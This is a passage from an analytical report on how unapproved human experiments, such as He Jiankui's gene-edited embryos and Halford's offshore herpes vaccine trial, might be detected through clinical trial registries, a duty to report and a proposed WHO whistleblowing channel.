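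Some confidants, such as the Stanford paediatrician, believed their private advice had worked. This mistake is easy to make because an adviser who hears nothing more can't tell whether the researcher has dropped the plan or stopped talking to critics. Confronting a colleague can stop a violation early, but only if somebody checks afterwards.

Business ties gave a few people a reason to stay silent. In *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (2020), Schaefer, Labude and colleagues note that He Jiankui had built an international network of collaborators for several biotechnology ventures. An adviser who exposed a company's founder would probably have damaged the company too. Genetic Literacy Project's *Biologist Craig Mello knew about the CRISPR babies* (2019) treats the silence of one such adviser as a sign of a wider problem with the culture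 around questionable research. That seems right, since academics with no known stake in He's companies also kept quiet.

The most common explanation for this silence is the lack of a global oversight body. Whistleblowers usually raise a concern inside their own organisation, often more than once, before they go outside it. Most of the people who knew of He Jiankui's work had no internal channel to try first because, as Chen and colleagues point out, they did not belong to his organisation. Chen and colleagues add that these people lived abroad and may not have known how China regulated such work.

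Having someone to report to would have helped, but probably less than this explanation implies. The scientists in the 2008 survey worked at institutions with officials who could receive a complaint, and more than a third of the incidents still went unreported. Some witnesses don't know that a reporting channel exists. One European researcher wrote that they had "no idea where I can report this". Others doubt that the channel works. In *Assessing research misconduct in Iran*, 72.9% of medical faculty members thought that a typical research coordinator would not report a principal investigator who broke the rules. Those who rated their institution's policies as effective were more likely to expect a report.

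### Is there a duty to report?

Many scientists already think they ought to speak up. A large majority of the 33 researchers in Switzerland interviewed for *Is failure to raise concerns about misconduct a breach of integrity?* said failing to raise concerns compromises research integrity. The US National Academy of Sciences has spoken of an "obligation to act" on suspected misconduct. But Kofler doubts that many highly established scientists would have recognised an obligation to speak up about the gene-edited babies. She blames a culture that prizes independence, ambition and objectivity over compassion and humility, and she puts more hope in training than in punishment.

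The simplest argument for a duty to speak up is that people should prevent serious harm when they can do so at little risk to themselves. Chen and colleagues reject this argument for He Jiankui's confidants because speaking up could have harmed them seriously. Even without formal retaliation, their own colleagues might have seen them as troublemakers and refused to work with them.

They prefer to base the duty to report on the scientific profession. Codes of conduct tell scientists to report suspected wrongdoing because such wrongdoing undermines the trustworthiness of research, and a professional obligation can hold even when it is burdensome, as a lifeguard's does. Schaefer and colleagues also base the responsibility on trustworthiness. *Germline genome modification through novel political, ethical, and social lenses* adds that scientists depend on public trust for their funding and for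 people willing to take part in studies. It is reasonable to expect scientists who accept these benefits to help protect that trust.

This argument is good when applied to established scientists, but weaker for a doctoral student whose supervisor controls their degree, because the student would be making a sacrifice with little protection from the profession. It would be more reasonable to expect junior researchers to take the evidence to someone senior, who would then have the duty to report it.

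A duty to report could also produce false accusations. Barlevy and colleagues worry about vigilantism, with "people telling on everyone else", and ask what a scientist should do about hearsay. If about a quarter of the incidents that witnesses call misconduct fall outside the official definition, requiring people to report every suspicion would send investigators many cases they could not pursue and put some innocent people under suspicion. Anyone who feared punishment for staying silent would have good reason to report even weak evidence.

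Chen and colleagues accept that publishing private messages could also discourage honest discussion, since outsiders may misread them without the context. It could also let competitors take ideas before they are ready. Heritable genome editing needs honest discussion more than most fields because its rules are still in dispute. Researchers should be able to ask whether an experiment could ever be justified without colleagues treating the question as an admission of wrongdoing.

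The most awkward objection to a duty to report is that rule-breakers would stop confiding in anyone who had one. He Jiankui already did this to some extent when he cut off a critic. If every confidant had to report, the next person in his position might tell only close allies, and the community would lose both a chance to dissuade them and a possible source of evidence. How much it would lose is uncertain. Private advice did not stop He Jiankui, but colleagues may have talked other researchers out of bad plans without anyone else hearing about it. Secrecy would also hinder rule-breakers. He Jiankui wanted investors, expert advice and help with publication, and he could not have sought them without telling people something.

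A duty to report would avoid much of the trouble if it applied only when someone had direct evidence that a researcher had begun or scheduled a procedure that the field clearly rules out. Barlevy and colleagues suggest a list of such triggers, including embryo editing with the intent to implant. Under this rule, someone who received an email announcing a pregnancy from an edited embryo would have to report it, while speculative conversations would stay private.

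It would also help to assign the duty to report to particular people, such as a company's scientific advisers or the chair of a conference committee. In the volunteer's dilemma, a group does best when everyone knows whose job it is. A general obligation on all scientists doesn't settle who should report, and in 2008, when the National Academy's "obligation to act" was already in place, more than a third of observed incidents had gone unreported.

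## Clinical trial registries as a way to find unapproved experiments

Outsiders can read a trial registry entry even if no one who knows about the study dares to speak up, and He Jiankui's late entry helped a reporter expose him. But medical editors and lawmakers introduced registration to solve a different problem, for which registries are much better suited.

### How registration became compulsory

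Trial registries were originally meant to address the problem of hidden results. If researchers run ten trials of a drug and publish only the three in which it seemed to work, doctors will think the drug is better than it is, because they don't know about the other seven. If every trial has a public entry before it starts, anyone can see later which ones never had their results published. The entry also records what the researchers planned to measure, which makes it harder for them to switch quietly to whichever outcome looked best.

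In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) called this problem "selective awareness" of trials and announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it by the time the first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and researchers with older trials had until that September to register them. *Is this clinical trial fully registered?* (2005), a follow-up ICMJE statement, adopted a WHO list of 20 items as the minimum content of a registry entry.

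A 2007 US law made registration a legal duty for some trials. According to Holst and Carlisle's *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* (2024), it allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols, and it does not require prospective registration of phase 1 trials, the small early tests of safety. The Declaration of Helsinki, which is a professional code rather than a law, makes no such exceptions. Under the US law, researchers must also post results within a year of primary completion, roughly when they finish collecting data on the main outcome, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026).

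A researcher who registers an American trial two weeks late may obey the law but break both the journals' rule and the declaration. The gap for phase 1 trials matters more for finding rogue experiments, because phase 1 trials are normally the first to test a treatment in people.

These rules have produced a large public record. *The international clinical trials registry platform (ICTRP)* reports 689,793 trials in the WHO's pooled database for 1990 to 2020.

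### What an entry contains and who checks it

ANZCTR's *A randomized, double blind, placebo-controlled, parallel group, pilot study* (2015), an entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry, describes a test of a vaccine against genital herpes. It lists the ethics application as approved and is labelled "Prospectively registered". The researchers submitted the entry on 14 January 2015, and it was registered on 4 February. A notice warns that listing a study does not mean the registry endorses it.

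Researchers supply this information themselves. ClinicalTrials.gov, the registry run by the US National Institutes of Health, lets them enter a study before an ethics committee has approved it if they mark it as not yet recruiting, so an entry without an approval can be within the rules. The registry's *Frequently Asked Questions* tell researchers to obtain approval before they change that status, and to update the record when they have it.

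Weber, Pscheidl and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of ethics approval as part of a research integrity assessment*, checked whether 188 trials of COVID-19 treatments and preventives had ethics approval. They found that most registries require proof of approval but several do not always enforce this. ClinicalTrials.gov, which held most of the trials, does not provide ethics details as standard. All 15 trials with entries in ISRCTN, a registry that works with the British research authorities, passed the team's ethics check. None of the seven in the Chinese registry passed, because their ethics details were missing or inconsistent.

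Even when an entry names a committee, a reader may not be able to tell what the committee approved. *An analysis of deficiencies in the ethics committee data* (Chakraborty, Shreya and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,359 trials in India's registry and found about 30 kinds of defect. Three trials named no committee, and another listed 39 sites but only one committee. In another entry, someone had used a committee field to explain that approval was conditional and to ask the registry to "please consider this". The team could match every hospital to its committee in only 40% of the 236 trials that listed several hospitals and an equal number of committees.

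Checking with the committee itself would settle most of these doubts, but neither team did. Weber and colleagues instead looked for the committees in official directories and could not find 14 of them. No global list of ethics committees exists, so a committee missing from the directories may be invented, defunct or just hard to find in English. Asking the researcher, as the Chinese registry did with He Jiankui, is a poor substitute, because someone who has forged an approval can send in the forgery.

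### What a comparison of records can reveal

A registry reveals a violation only when somebody compares it with another record. The simplest way to do this is to take a paper or a clinic's advertisement and look for the matching entry. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment*, a companion to the study of ethics approvals, did this for COVID-19 trials and found 12 with no entry. Failing to register a trial breaks a norm but is weak evidence of anything worse, since four of the 12 passed Weber and colleagues' ethics check.

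One can also compare the date of ethics approval with the date the trial began. Weber and colleagues could find an approval date for only 80 of their 188 trials. In 63 of these, approval came before the trial began at one or more sites. In three it seemed to come afterwards, and in 14 the sources gave different start dates for the trial.

The easiest check is whether researchers registered a trial before starting it. Many still don't, although on-time registration has become more common. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which the share of trials registered on time rose from 3% in 2009 to 21% in 2013. More recent studies found rates of 58.6% in rheumatology and 69% in Switzerland. During the first surge of COVID-19 research, researchers registered 37.8% of 490 active trials late,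 according to *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic*. Late registration was more common in the Chinese registry (46.9%) than on ClinicalTrials.gov (23.3%).

Blanco and colleagues also followed 176 trials that researchers had submitted to *The BMJ* between 2019 and 2021 without proper registration. Of these, 146 were registered late (by a median of 193 days), 23 were not registered, and seven were in registries that the ICMJE does not accept. Eventually, 155 of the 176 were published, 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Only 24 papers disclosed the problem.

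*The BMJ* later began asking authors whether they had registered their trials in advance. Of 72 authors who had registered late and answered the question, 60 wrongly said yes. Some of them probably misunderstood the question or thought that ethics approval counted as registration.

Late registration is so common that it is nearly useless as a sign of an unapproved experiment. He Jiankui registered his trial about a year and a half late, and a quarter of the late trials in the *BMJ* sample were at least 538 days late, which is about the same. Sorting all registry entries by delay would not have distinguished him from the many researchers who were disorganised but honest.

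Researchers can also hide that they registered a trial late, because ClinicalTrials.gov lets them change the start date at any time. If they move it to after the registration date, the trial appears to have been registered before it began. Holst and Carlisle compared old and new versions of 11,908 entries from 2015 and found this kind of change in 235 (2.0%), two thirds of them after the trial was over. None of the 113 resulting papers they examined mentioned the change, and 12 stated that the trial had been registered prospectively. Some of the edits may be honest corrections. The registry makes every old version public, but on a history page that few readers would open. Holst and Carlisle wrote free software to collect these histories because checking them by hand is too slow.

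An entry that nobody updates is the hardest to interpret, because the researchers may have abandoned the trial, forgotten the registry or found something they did not want to report. Registries can also list conflicting information about whether the same trial has finished.

### Missing results and the missing fines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the American rules. In 2026 it found that 29.6% of the trials it analysed lacked legally required results, according to the law firm King & Spalding. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, Greenberg Traurig reports.

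Reminders are informal, and the FDA's first official step is a pre-notice, which invites the recipient to fix the problem. If that fails, the agency can issue a notice of noncompliance, and after 30 more days it can impose a fine of up to $10,000 a day. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* counts 232 pre-notices since 2013, eight notices and no fines. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page names the eight recipients and lists no fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, when the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to start imposing fines, the agency declined but agreed to publish its pre-notices.

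The pre-notices may work well enough that fines are rarely needed. But 232 pre-notices in 13 years is very few compared with the 3,000 trials covered by a single round of reminders, so a sponsor who ignores the law has little reason to expect punishment.

Heavier fines would do little to expose unapproved experiments, because a search for overdue results finds only trials that someone has registered. The FDA's reminders, for example, concerned registered trials with overdue paperwork.

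### Clinics that used the registry as advertising

Some businesses that broke the rules were eager to register their procedures. In the 2010s, many American clinics sold stem-cell treatments that the FDA had not approved. They often extracted a patient's fat, processed the cells and injected them elsewhere in the body. *ClinicalTrials.gov, stem cells and 'pay-to-participate' clinical studies* (Turner, 2017) showed that some of these clinics recruited customers by listing the procedures on ClinicalTrials.gov as studies.

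Leigh Turner, a bioethicist then at the University of Minnesota, found the studies by searching the registry for "stem cells" together with phrases such as "patient-funded" and "self-funded", DNA Science reports. Legitimate trials rarely charge participants. The search turned up at least 18 trials that did, according to the Daily Herald. EuroStemCell's *U.S. Businesses using ClinicalTrials.gov to market unproven and unlicensed stem cell interventions* notes that many listings did not disclose the fees. A search for those phrases would miss such listings, so the true number was probably higher.

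Turner argued that the FDA classifies cells prepared this way as drugs or biological products. The clinics therefore needed the agency's permission to run the trials and to charge for them, and they did not appear to have it. Medical Xpress lists further flaws, including the lack of adequate published laboratory and animal research before the clinics treated people.

Customers took the listing as a mark of quality. The Daily Herald describes women who each paid a South Florida clinic $5,000 for a treatment meant to help with macular degeneration, an eye disease. At least one had heard of it through ClinicalTrials.gov and believed she was joining a government-sanctioned study.

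A clinic could also keep a listed study technically free by selling the treatment separately. StemGenex told KFF Health News' *Warning* that it charged nobody for its listed study. Patients first bought the company's stem-cell treatment, and could then volunteer for a study of how well it had worked. Because the treatment was not part of the study, a clinic could describe the study accurately in its entry without mentioning what patients had to pay before they could join.

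Turner wanted the registry's staff to check whether each study had ethics approval and, where necessary, the FDA's permission. *NIH Considers Action on Pay-to-Participate Trials* (2017) reported that the National Institutes of Health was considering action, but a registry official told KFF Health News that entries were unlikely to include costs. A year later, according to the COPD Foundation's *Co-opting of ClinicalTrials.gov by Patient-funded Studies*, Turner and four colleagues were still objecting to the registry's listing of paid lung disease studies that the FDA had not reviewed. Paid trials have continued. *Clinical use of autologous cell-based therapies in an evolving regulatory landscape* surveyed people who had received treatments made from their own cells. Of these, 41 said they had paid to take part in a trial, and 21 of those got none of the money back.

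The registry helped to some extent, because the clinics had published evidence against themselves that one academic could find with a few search terms. But the entries had been attracting customers before then, and would have attracted fewer if the registry's staff had run the same search before posting them.

### William Halford's herpes vaccine

William Halford, a microbiologist at Southern Illinois University, believed he had a vaccine that could treat genital herpes. He had a federal grant to test it on animals. In 2011, shortly after a cancer diagnosis, he began injecting himself with it.

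After testing the vaccine on himself, Halford apparently tested it on at least 15 other people between 2011 and 2014, without approval from an ethics committee or the FDA, according to a 2022 letter from HHS to the university. KFF Health News' *Years Before Heading Offshore, Herpes Researcher Experimented On People In U.S.* reports that some of this took place in two hotels near his laboratory, where he injected at least eight herpes patients in 2013. In 2012 he told one participant that "all this research conflicts with the laws" on human experiments and asked for strict confidentiality. The university later searched his records and found no protocol or consent documents.

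In 2015 Halford co-founded a company, Rational Vaccines, and the next year he ran a trial on the Caribbean island of St. Kitts, where twenty people received injections in a house. KFF Health News' *Desperate Quest For Herpes Cure Launched ‘Rogue’ Trial* reports that the consent forms acknowledged he was flouting FDA rules. Rational Vaccines (2017) says participants received the protocol in advance, along with clear procedures for reporting side effects. Several participants told KFF Health News that Halford had brushed their symptoms aside, and two whom he dropped from the trial said he stopped sending them follow-up questionnaires. No ethics committee oversaw the work, and the government of St. Kitts and Nevis said nobody had approached its health authorities about it, according to Scientific American.

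Unlike the hotel injections, the island trial was hardly secret after it ended. Halford presented it at a university technology event on 13 October 2016, and the company announced "stunning" results in a press release a few days later. Caribbean News Service reports that reviewers for the journal *Future Virology* pointed out the missing ethics review before the journal rejected his paper. A nurse practitioner in Oregon had refused to join the trial before it began. In April 2017, university officials were among the invited speakers at a press conference celebrating a large investment in the company.

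Halford died in June 2017. At the end of July, the company's chief executive told the head of the university's ethics committee about the earlier injections. KFF Health News exposed the island trial in August in *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules*. The federal office that protects research participants learned of the trial from a reporter's inquiry on 1 September, more than a year after the last injection on the island. The university's ethics committee concluded that Halford had wilfully evaded it. In 2022 the federal office closed the case without action, partly because Halford was dead and partly because it doubted it could hold the university responsible.

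None of these accounts mentions a registry helping to expose the experiments. American law may not have required the island trial to be registered, since it was an early test and the FDA says it has no jurisdiction over offshore trials that don't seek its approval, but the journals' rule and the Declaration of Helsinki did. Anyone who heard the October presentation could have searched for a registry entry and asked which committee had approved the study. The trial was over by then, but one participant says that Halford later gave him booster shots in Illinois, and asking promptly might have prevented those.

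### Why a screen would raise mostly false alarms

Registry staff could use a program to look for unapproved experiments instead of waiting for a reporter or a bioethicist to find them. The program might flag entries that name no ethics committee, give an approval date after the start date, or name a committee that appears in no directory.

Unapproved experiments are probably rare, so most of the program's alarms may be false. Take an invented example in which a registry holds 50,000 entries, of which 20 describe experiments that no committee approved. Suppose the program flags 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then raises 16 true alarms (0.8 × 20) and about 500 false ones (0.01 × 49,980), so only about 3% of its alarms are real. It also misses four of the unapproved experiments.

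Changing the program's accuracy gives the following results.

| Unapproved trials caught | Approved trials wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 16 | 500 | 3% |
| 100% | 1% | 20 | 500 | 4% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 16 | 50 | 24% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth raises the share of alarms that are real eightfold, while catching every unapproved trial barely raises it. Registry staff would therefore gain most from cleaner data on approved trials.

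Even the first version of the program would be worth having, because about one in 32 of the entries it flags is unapproved, compared with one in 2,500 of all entries screened. If each flagged entry took half a day to resolve, all 516 would take one person about a year, which a large registry could afford.

Real data are much messier than this. Weber and colleagues first found incomplete ethics information for 110 of their 188 trials. They sent queries about 95 of these and got no reply for 70. In the end, 89 trials were still in doubt, and the team had confirmed no cases of missing approval. If a screen left the same proportion of 50,000 entries unresolved, staff would face more than 23,000 open cases. Keyword searches are also imperfect. WHO's *Human Genome Editing Registry* (2020) acknowledges that its filter can flag irrelevant trials and miss relevant ones.

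Better entries would help more than a cleverer program. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that each entry should give the ethics committee's official registration number and show which committee covers which hospital, and that the software should reject entries without this information. Staff could then check most approvals against a list. Sense about Science's *The AllTrials Campaign* reports that the UK's Health Research Authority, which oversees ethics review, already works with ISRCTN to streamline registration. If the body that approves a trial also sends the trial's details to the registry, nobody has to match the two records afterwards, and a forged approval becomes much harder to pass off.

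These improvements apply only to registered trials. All 20 unapproved experiments in the example are in the registry, but Halford's hotel injections had no protocol to register.

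## The WHO's genome-editing registry and its proposed reporting mechanism

In December 2018, weeks after the news of the gene-edited twins, the World Health Organization set up a committee of 18 experts to advise it on governing human genome editing. The committee asked for a registry of genome-editing studies, and later for a channel through which anyone could report suspect ones. The WHO launched the registry in 2019 but does not seem to have created the reporting channel.

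### A filter on other registries

The committee called for a registry at its first meeting, in March 2019. The WHO can't force anyone to register. Axios' *World Health Organization calls for strong gene editing framework* (2019) reports that Margaret Hamburg, the committee's co-chair, hoped funders and publishers would partly enforce registration by turning away unregistered studies. In August the committee approved the first phase of the registry and, according to *Public health round-up*, called on all researchers in the field to register their trials.

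The registry is a search filter that picks out trials in the ICTRP that seem to involve genome editing. Researchers don't register trials with the WHO directly, so the registry was quick to set up and created little extra work. Pink Sheet's *WHO OKs New Genome Editing Registry, Calls For Governance Framework* reports that the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, was glad that the registry would burden companies less than it had expected. But the filter can find only what researchers have already entered in other registries, so it has the same gaps and delays.

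The registry's first phase, which the WHO calls a pilot, covers clinical trials of somatic and germline editing. Somatic editing changes cells in a patient's body in ways that descendants do not inherit. Germline editing changes embryos, eggs, sperm or the cells that produce them. A second phase would add laboratory research on human embryos, and on germline cells used to make embryos, even if nobody intends a pregnancy. WHO's *Human Genome Editing (HGE) Registry* calls failure to register relevant work a "fundamental violation" of responsible science, but mentions no penalty.

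The second phase would be more useful for early detection, because researchers normally edit embryos in a laboratory before they try to start a pregnancy. In mid-2026, nearly seven years after the launch, the WHO's web page still described this phase in the future tense.

### The first 81 trials

*Inadequate reporting quality of registered genome editing trials* examined the filter and the entries it found. In November 2020 the research team searched the WHO registry and added trials from two published reviews, for a total of 122. They removed 41, including duplicates, laboratory studies, diagnostic tests and trials that the filter had wrongly identified. Of the remaining 81, about 70% concerned cancer and nearly half took place in China.

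The filter had missed 13 of the 81 trials, and the team found those 13 only in the reviews. The filter probably missed others too. It found 47 of the 60 trials in the reviews, or 78%. If it found the same share of all registered genome-editing trials, its total of 68 would imply that about 87 existed (68 ÷ 0.78), six more than the team knew of. Even this may be too low, because clearly described trials are easier for both reviewers and filters to find.

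Many entries lacked basic information. About 31% had no information on the investigators, and 33 omitted the editing tool. Only 16% included the date or document number of the ethics approval, so readers could not easily check the approval for the rest. Researchers registered about 68% of the trials before starting them, better than the 42% the team cites for randomised trials in general.

Only three trials had posted results in a registry. The registry entry for a lung cancer trial that used edited immune cells recorded no deaths, but the published article reported that 11 of the 12 participants had died within two years as their tumours progressed.

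The sample contained one trial on embryos, He Jiankui's. The official reason for its withdrawal, missing data on individual participants, does not indicate that the ethics approval was forged or that children were born.

### How the committee wanted to improve the registry

In 2021, the WHO committee recommended that the WHO list only trials that an ethics committee has approved, and that national registries ask for details of the approval. It also recommended that registries tag relevant trials with a keyword such as "human genome editing", so that the filter misses fewer of them, and that a small group of experts monitor the entries and highlight any trials of concern.

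Requiring ethics approval would stop clinics from using the WHO's list as advertising, but it could make violations harder to detect through the registry. If the WHO left out every trial without a valid approval, a reporter who searched the registry for an experiment like He Jiankui's would find nothing. The committee's plan avoids this problem if the WHO follows all of it, because the experts would also publicly identify trials that had raised concerns by failing the criteria. These warnings would be more useful for finding rule-breakers than the list of accepted trials.

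The committee also changed its plan for laboratory research. It now wanted the WHO to help scientists create a separate registry, which another organisation might host. Funders, journals and professional societies would help put it into practice, but the committee did not specify a host or a budget.

### Proposals for a reporting channel

A scientist who takes part in an international project often has some idea where to report a problem. *Germline genome modification through novel political, ethical, and social lenses* cites Australian guidance for collaborators as an example. It finds no such route for a scientist who only hears about an experiment in another country. International statements on research integrity say that researchers should report misconduct to the appropriate authorities, but don't explain how. Schaefer and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that article, had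 proposed filling this gap with an international mechanism for reporting unethical germline experiments.

*Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), the report of an international commission convened by the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society, recommended something similar. It called for an easily found body to which people anywhere could report activity in any country, including countries with no rules on heritable editing. The body would keep the reporter anonymous and tell the national regulator about the complaint. Nobody would publish the details until the regulator had investigated, to protect people and businesses from false accusations. The commission knew of no exact precedent, but pointed to the World Anti-Doping Agency, which lets anyone report a suspected doping violation.

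The WHO committee's version, published a year later, is broader. It covers "illegal, unregistered, unethical and unsafe" work of any kind on human genome editing, so a patient could use it to report a clinic selling an unproven somatic treatment. The committee also thought such a mechanism should eventually cover other emerging technologies. The WHO would, at least initially, receive reports and pass each one to whichever partner was best placed to act, such as a regulator, ministry, scientific academy, journal, professional society or funder. The committee wanted a transparent process for investigations, as well as support and protection for people who report.

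The commission proposed anonymous reporting, while the committee proposed confidential reporting. In a strictly anonymous system, even the staff do not know who sent the report, so nobody can force them to reveal the name. In a confidential system, the staff know the name but keep it secret. They can then ask the reporter questions, which matters a great deal when the only evidence is a forwarded email. A channel could offer both options and let the reporter choose.

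### One report, from intake to publication

Suppose an embryologist in Canada gets a message from a former classmate who works at a private fertility clinic abroad. The clinic has edited several embryos to lower the risk of heart disease and plans to transfer one to a patient in six weeks. The embryologist has no connection with the clinic and does not want the classmate to lose their job.

An embryologist who knows the channel exists fills in a form stating who plans to do what, where and when, and attaches the message. A busy channel would also receive rumours, quarrels between competitors and complaints about ordinary fertility treatment, so staff need a rule for setting priorities. They should handle a dated plan to transfer an edited embryo first.

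The staff then have to protect both the embryologist and the classmate, and removing their names may not be enough. If only four employees know the date of the transfer, the clinic can tell from a letter that mentions the date that one of them has talked. The staff could leave out the date and suggest that the regulator inspect all of the clinic's embryo work, but a vaguer letter is easier to ignore.

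Other people may have heard about the same clinic. *A secure procedure for early career scientists to report apparent misconduct* describes a way to connect them. An official holds the reports in confidence and checks whether there are several about the same scientist or laboratory. If there are, the official tells each person who reported that other reports exist, without revealing who sent them or what they contain, and asks what may be shared. Those people can then decide whether to go ahead together.

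This could have helped He Jiankui's confidants, many of whom did not know who else knew. Several separate reports would also have been more convincing than one. But the procedure leaves the decision to the people who reported, who may decide to do nothing. That is reasonable for a dispute about old data, but too slow for an embryo transfer six weeks away. A channel for genome editing would need permission to act on a single report when someone is about to start a pregnancy.

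Next, the staff check what they can remotely. They can search the registries for a matching trial, find out whether the clinic has a licence, and ask an independent expert whether the message makes technical sense. They can't enter the clinic or demand its records, so at best they can establish that the report is credible enough to pass on.

The report is most likely to stall at the transfer to a national authority, and some countries may have no suitable authority. In a 2018 survey of fertility societies cited by the National Academies, 64% of responding countries had legislation on assisted reproduction. The WHO committee recommended a policy statement that genome-editing research should take place only in countries with rules and oversight, but a clinic that moved abroad to avoid oversight would have little reason to obey it. Something similar has already happened with "three-person IVF",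 which uses a donor's mitochondria and is prohibited in the United States. According to Emma McDonald Kennedy (2026), an investigation by the news site STAT showed that businesses now routinely offer it to foreign customers in countries that lack regulation.

An authority may also exist but be unwilling to act. He Jiankui had received generous support from China's central and local governments. Chen and colleagues report that when the births became public, the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, first celebrated them as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the item as condemnation spread. A confidential warning in early 2018 would have gone to officials in the same system. They might have quietly stopped the experiment, since it broke Chinese guidelines, or shelved the warning. The authorities did act quickly once the case had drawn worldwide attention.

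This is a serious problem for the commission's rule against publicity before an investigation, which protects innocent people but also lets an unwilling government keep a complaint secret by never investigating it. A deadline would help. If the regulator had not replied within, say, two weeks, the WHO could announce, without naming the clinic, that it had referred an urgent concern to that country and received no answer. This would put pressure on the government while protecting a clinic that might be innocent. It would also require the WHO to embarrass a member state, which it may be reluctant to do.

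The WHO can't order a government to do anything, though its public statements may have some influence. Its *Statement on governance and oversight of human genome editing* (2019) advised regulators and ethics authorities not to approve any clinical use of germline editing. The committee later wrote that this call "was heeded", citing Russia's refusal to approve Denis Rebrikov's plans. But the Russian ministry pointed to restrictions already in its own policies, and Rebrikov had announced his plans publicly, so the example is weak evidence that a private request would persuade a reluctant government to act.

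If the national authority fails, the WHO could send the report to one of the other partners on the committee's list. A funder can stop paying and a journal can refuse the paper, but neither has much power over a clinic funded by its patients' fees. The WHO could also send the report to patent holders. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts that holds patents on CRISPR, told the committee that it does not license the technology for clinical germline editing. However, a clinic can avoid a patent by moving to a country where it has no force.

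As a last step, the regulator can publish its findings if it confirms the report, so other clinics will learn that someone is paying attention. If it finds nothing wrong, it should at least tell the embryologist that it looked into the report, because people who never get an answer have little reason to use the channel again.

### What exists in late 2026

When the committee published its recommendations in July 2021, the WHO promised to act on several of them. UN News' *UN reports ‘leap forward’ in regulating DNA-altering technology to benefit all* (2021) reports that the WHO would convene a small expert committee on the registry and gather participants to develop the confidential reporting mechanism. The committee also recommended that the WHO's Science Division begin a review of progress within three years and finish it within 18 months. The review should therefore have started by July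 2024 and finished by about January 2026.

WHO's overview page on human genome editing describes the committee's work up to 2021. In mid-2026 it mentioned neither a reporting channel nor a review.

| Proposal | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Registry of clinical trials | Online since 2019, launched as a pilot |
| Registry of laboratory research on embryos | Still planned |
| Confidential reporting channel | Promised in 2021, no sign of a launch |
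| Review of progress | Due by about January 2026, no sign of publication |

The WHO may have done some of this work without announcing it. But a reporting channel is of little use if the public can't find it, and the commission had asked for a highly visible one. Scientists who learn of an edited pregnancy today are therefore in much the same position as He Jiankui's confidants were. They can write to the WHO, but it has not published a procedure for handling their letters.

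Lack of money probably explains part of the delay. The committee warned against giving the WHO tasks without funding, and noted little desire for new reporting mechanisms, partly because resources were short. It also expected the COVID-19 pandemic to limit the attention governments could give to genome editing.

In *Nuffield Council welcomes new international guidance on governance of human genome editing*, Peter Mills, assistant director of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, called the laboratory registry and a coordinated approach to whistleblowing "much needed". But he questioned whether any mechanism could secure the ethical development of heritable editing.

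### Would rule-breakers register?

Unscrupulous researchers may not use a registry, and the committee accepted that publicity would not necessarily stop them, according to Medical Xpress' *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research* (2021). Some may still register if they want to publish. He Jiankui did so, though late, to get his work into a leading journal. Hamburg's plan to involve publishers and funders relies on the same motive, so it works on people who want scientific recognition or public money, but not on a private clinic that wants neither.

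Defenders of registries can also reply that if honest researchers all register, a study's absence becomes evidence against it. This evidence is weaker the more often honest trials are missing too. In the study of 81 trials, researchers had registered about 68% before they began, and the WHO's filter found 84%. If late registration and the filter's misses are unrelated, only about 57% of honest trials (0.68 × 0.84) would appear in the WHO registry on the day they started, and the other 43% would be missing.

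If unapproved trials are always missing from the registry, finding that a trial is missing multiplies the odds that it is unapproved by about 2.3 (1 ÷ 0.43). An inspector's initial estimate of a 10% chance that a clinic's trial was unapproved would rise to about 20%, which might justify a telephone call to the clinic but hardly an accusation. If only 5% of honest trials were missing, a missing trial would raise the estimate from 10% to 69%. Prompt registration and a better filter would make the registry more useful for catching people who never register.

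The registry and the reporting channel would work best together. Staff would not look for a study they had never heard of, but a report would give them the name of a clinic to check against the registry.

The registry at present adds little to a report of heritable editing. *Germline genome modification through novel political, ethical, and social lenses* cites a survey of 106 countries that found none that explicitly permitted it, and the WHO has asked regulators everywhere to refuse approval. Anyone who transfers an edited embryo is therefore breaking a widely agreed standard, whether or not the trial is in a registry. A trial's absence from the registry would become important if a country began to allow such trials, because inspectors would then have to distinguish approved trials from unapproved ones.

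Companies that work openly on embryo editing are a useful test of who would register. Two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced in 2025 that they were researching it. A news item on the Center for Genetics and Society's page *WHO panel proposes new global registry for all CRISPR human experiments* reports that heritable editing came under intense scrutiny again in autumn 2026, after an opinion piece by Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics.

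Companies like these have good reasons to register, since they have already told the public what they are doing and will need the trust of regulators, investors and future parents. But the WHO's registry can't record them while they do only laboratory research, because its second phase has not begun. It therefore misses the companies most likely to cooperate at the stage when regulators would have the most time to respond.

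If the second phase opened, some honest companies might stay out to keep their methods from competitors. The WHO could reduce this problem by asking only for the purpose of the research, the laboratory's location, the ethics approval and whether anyone plans a pregnancy. A company would find it harder to justify withholding those details as trade secrets.

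## What happens to scientists who report misconduct, and what protects them

American scientists who suspect a colleague of faking research have an official reporting channel, which genome editing still lacks. Since 1989, federal rules have required universities that take public health money to deal with allegations of research misconduct. Pascal (2006) writes in *Complainant Issues in Research Misconduct*, an account from inside the Office of Research Integrity, that universities and the office rarely identify possible misconduct on their own. Detection therefore relies mostly on insiders, whose willingness to report depends partly on what happened to those who reported before them.

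### From the university to the Office of Research Integrity

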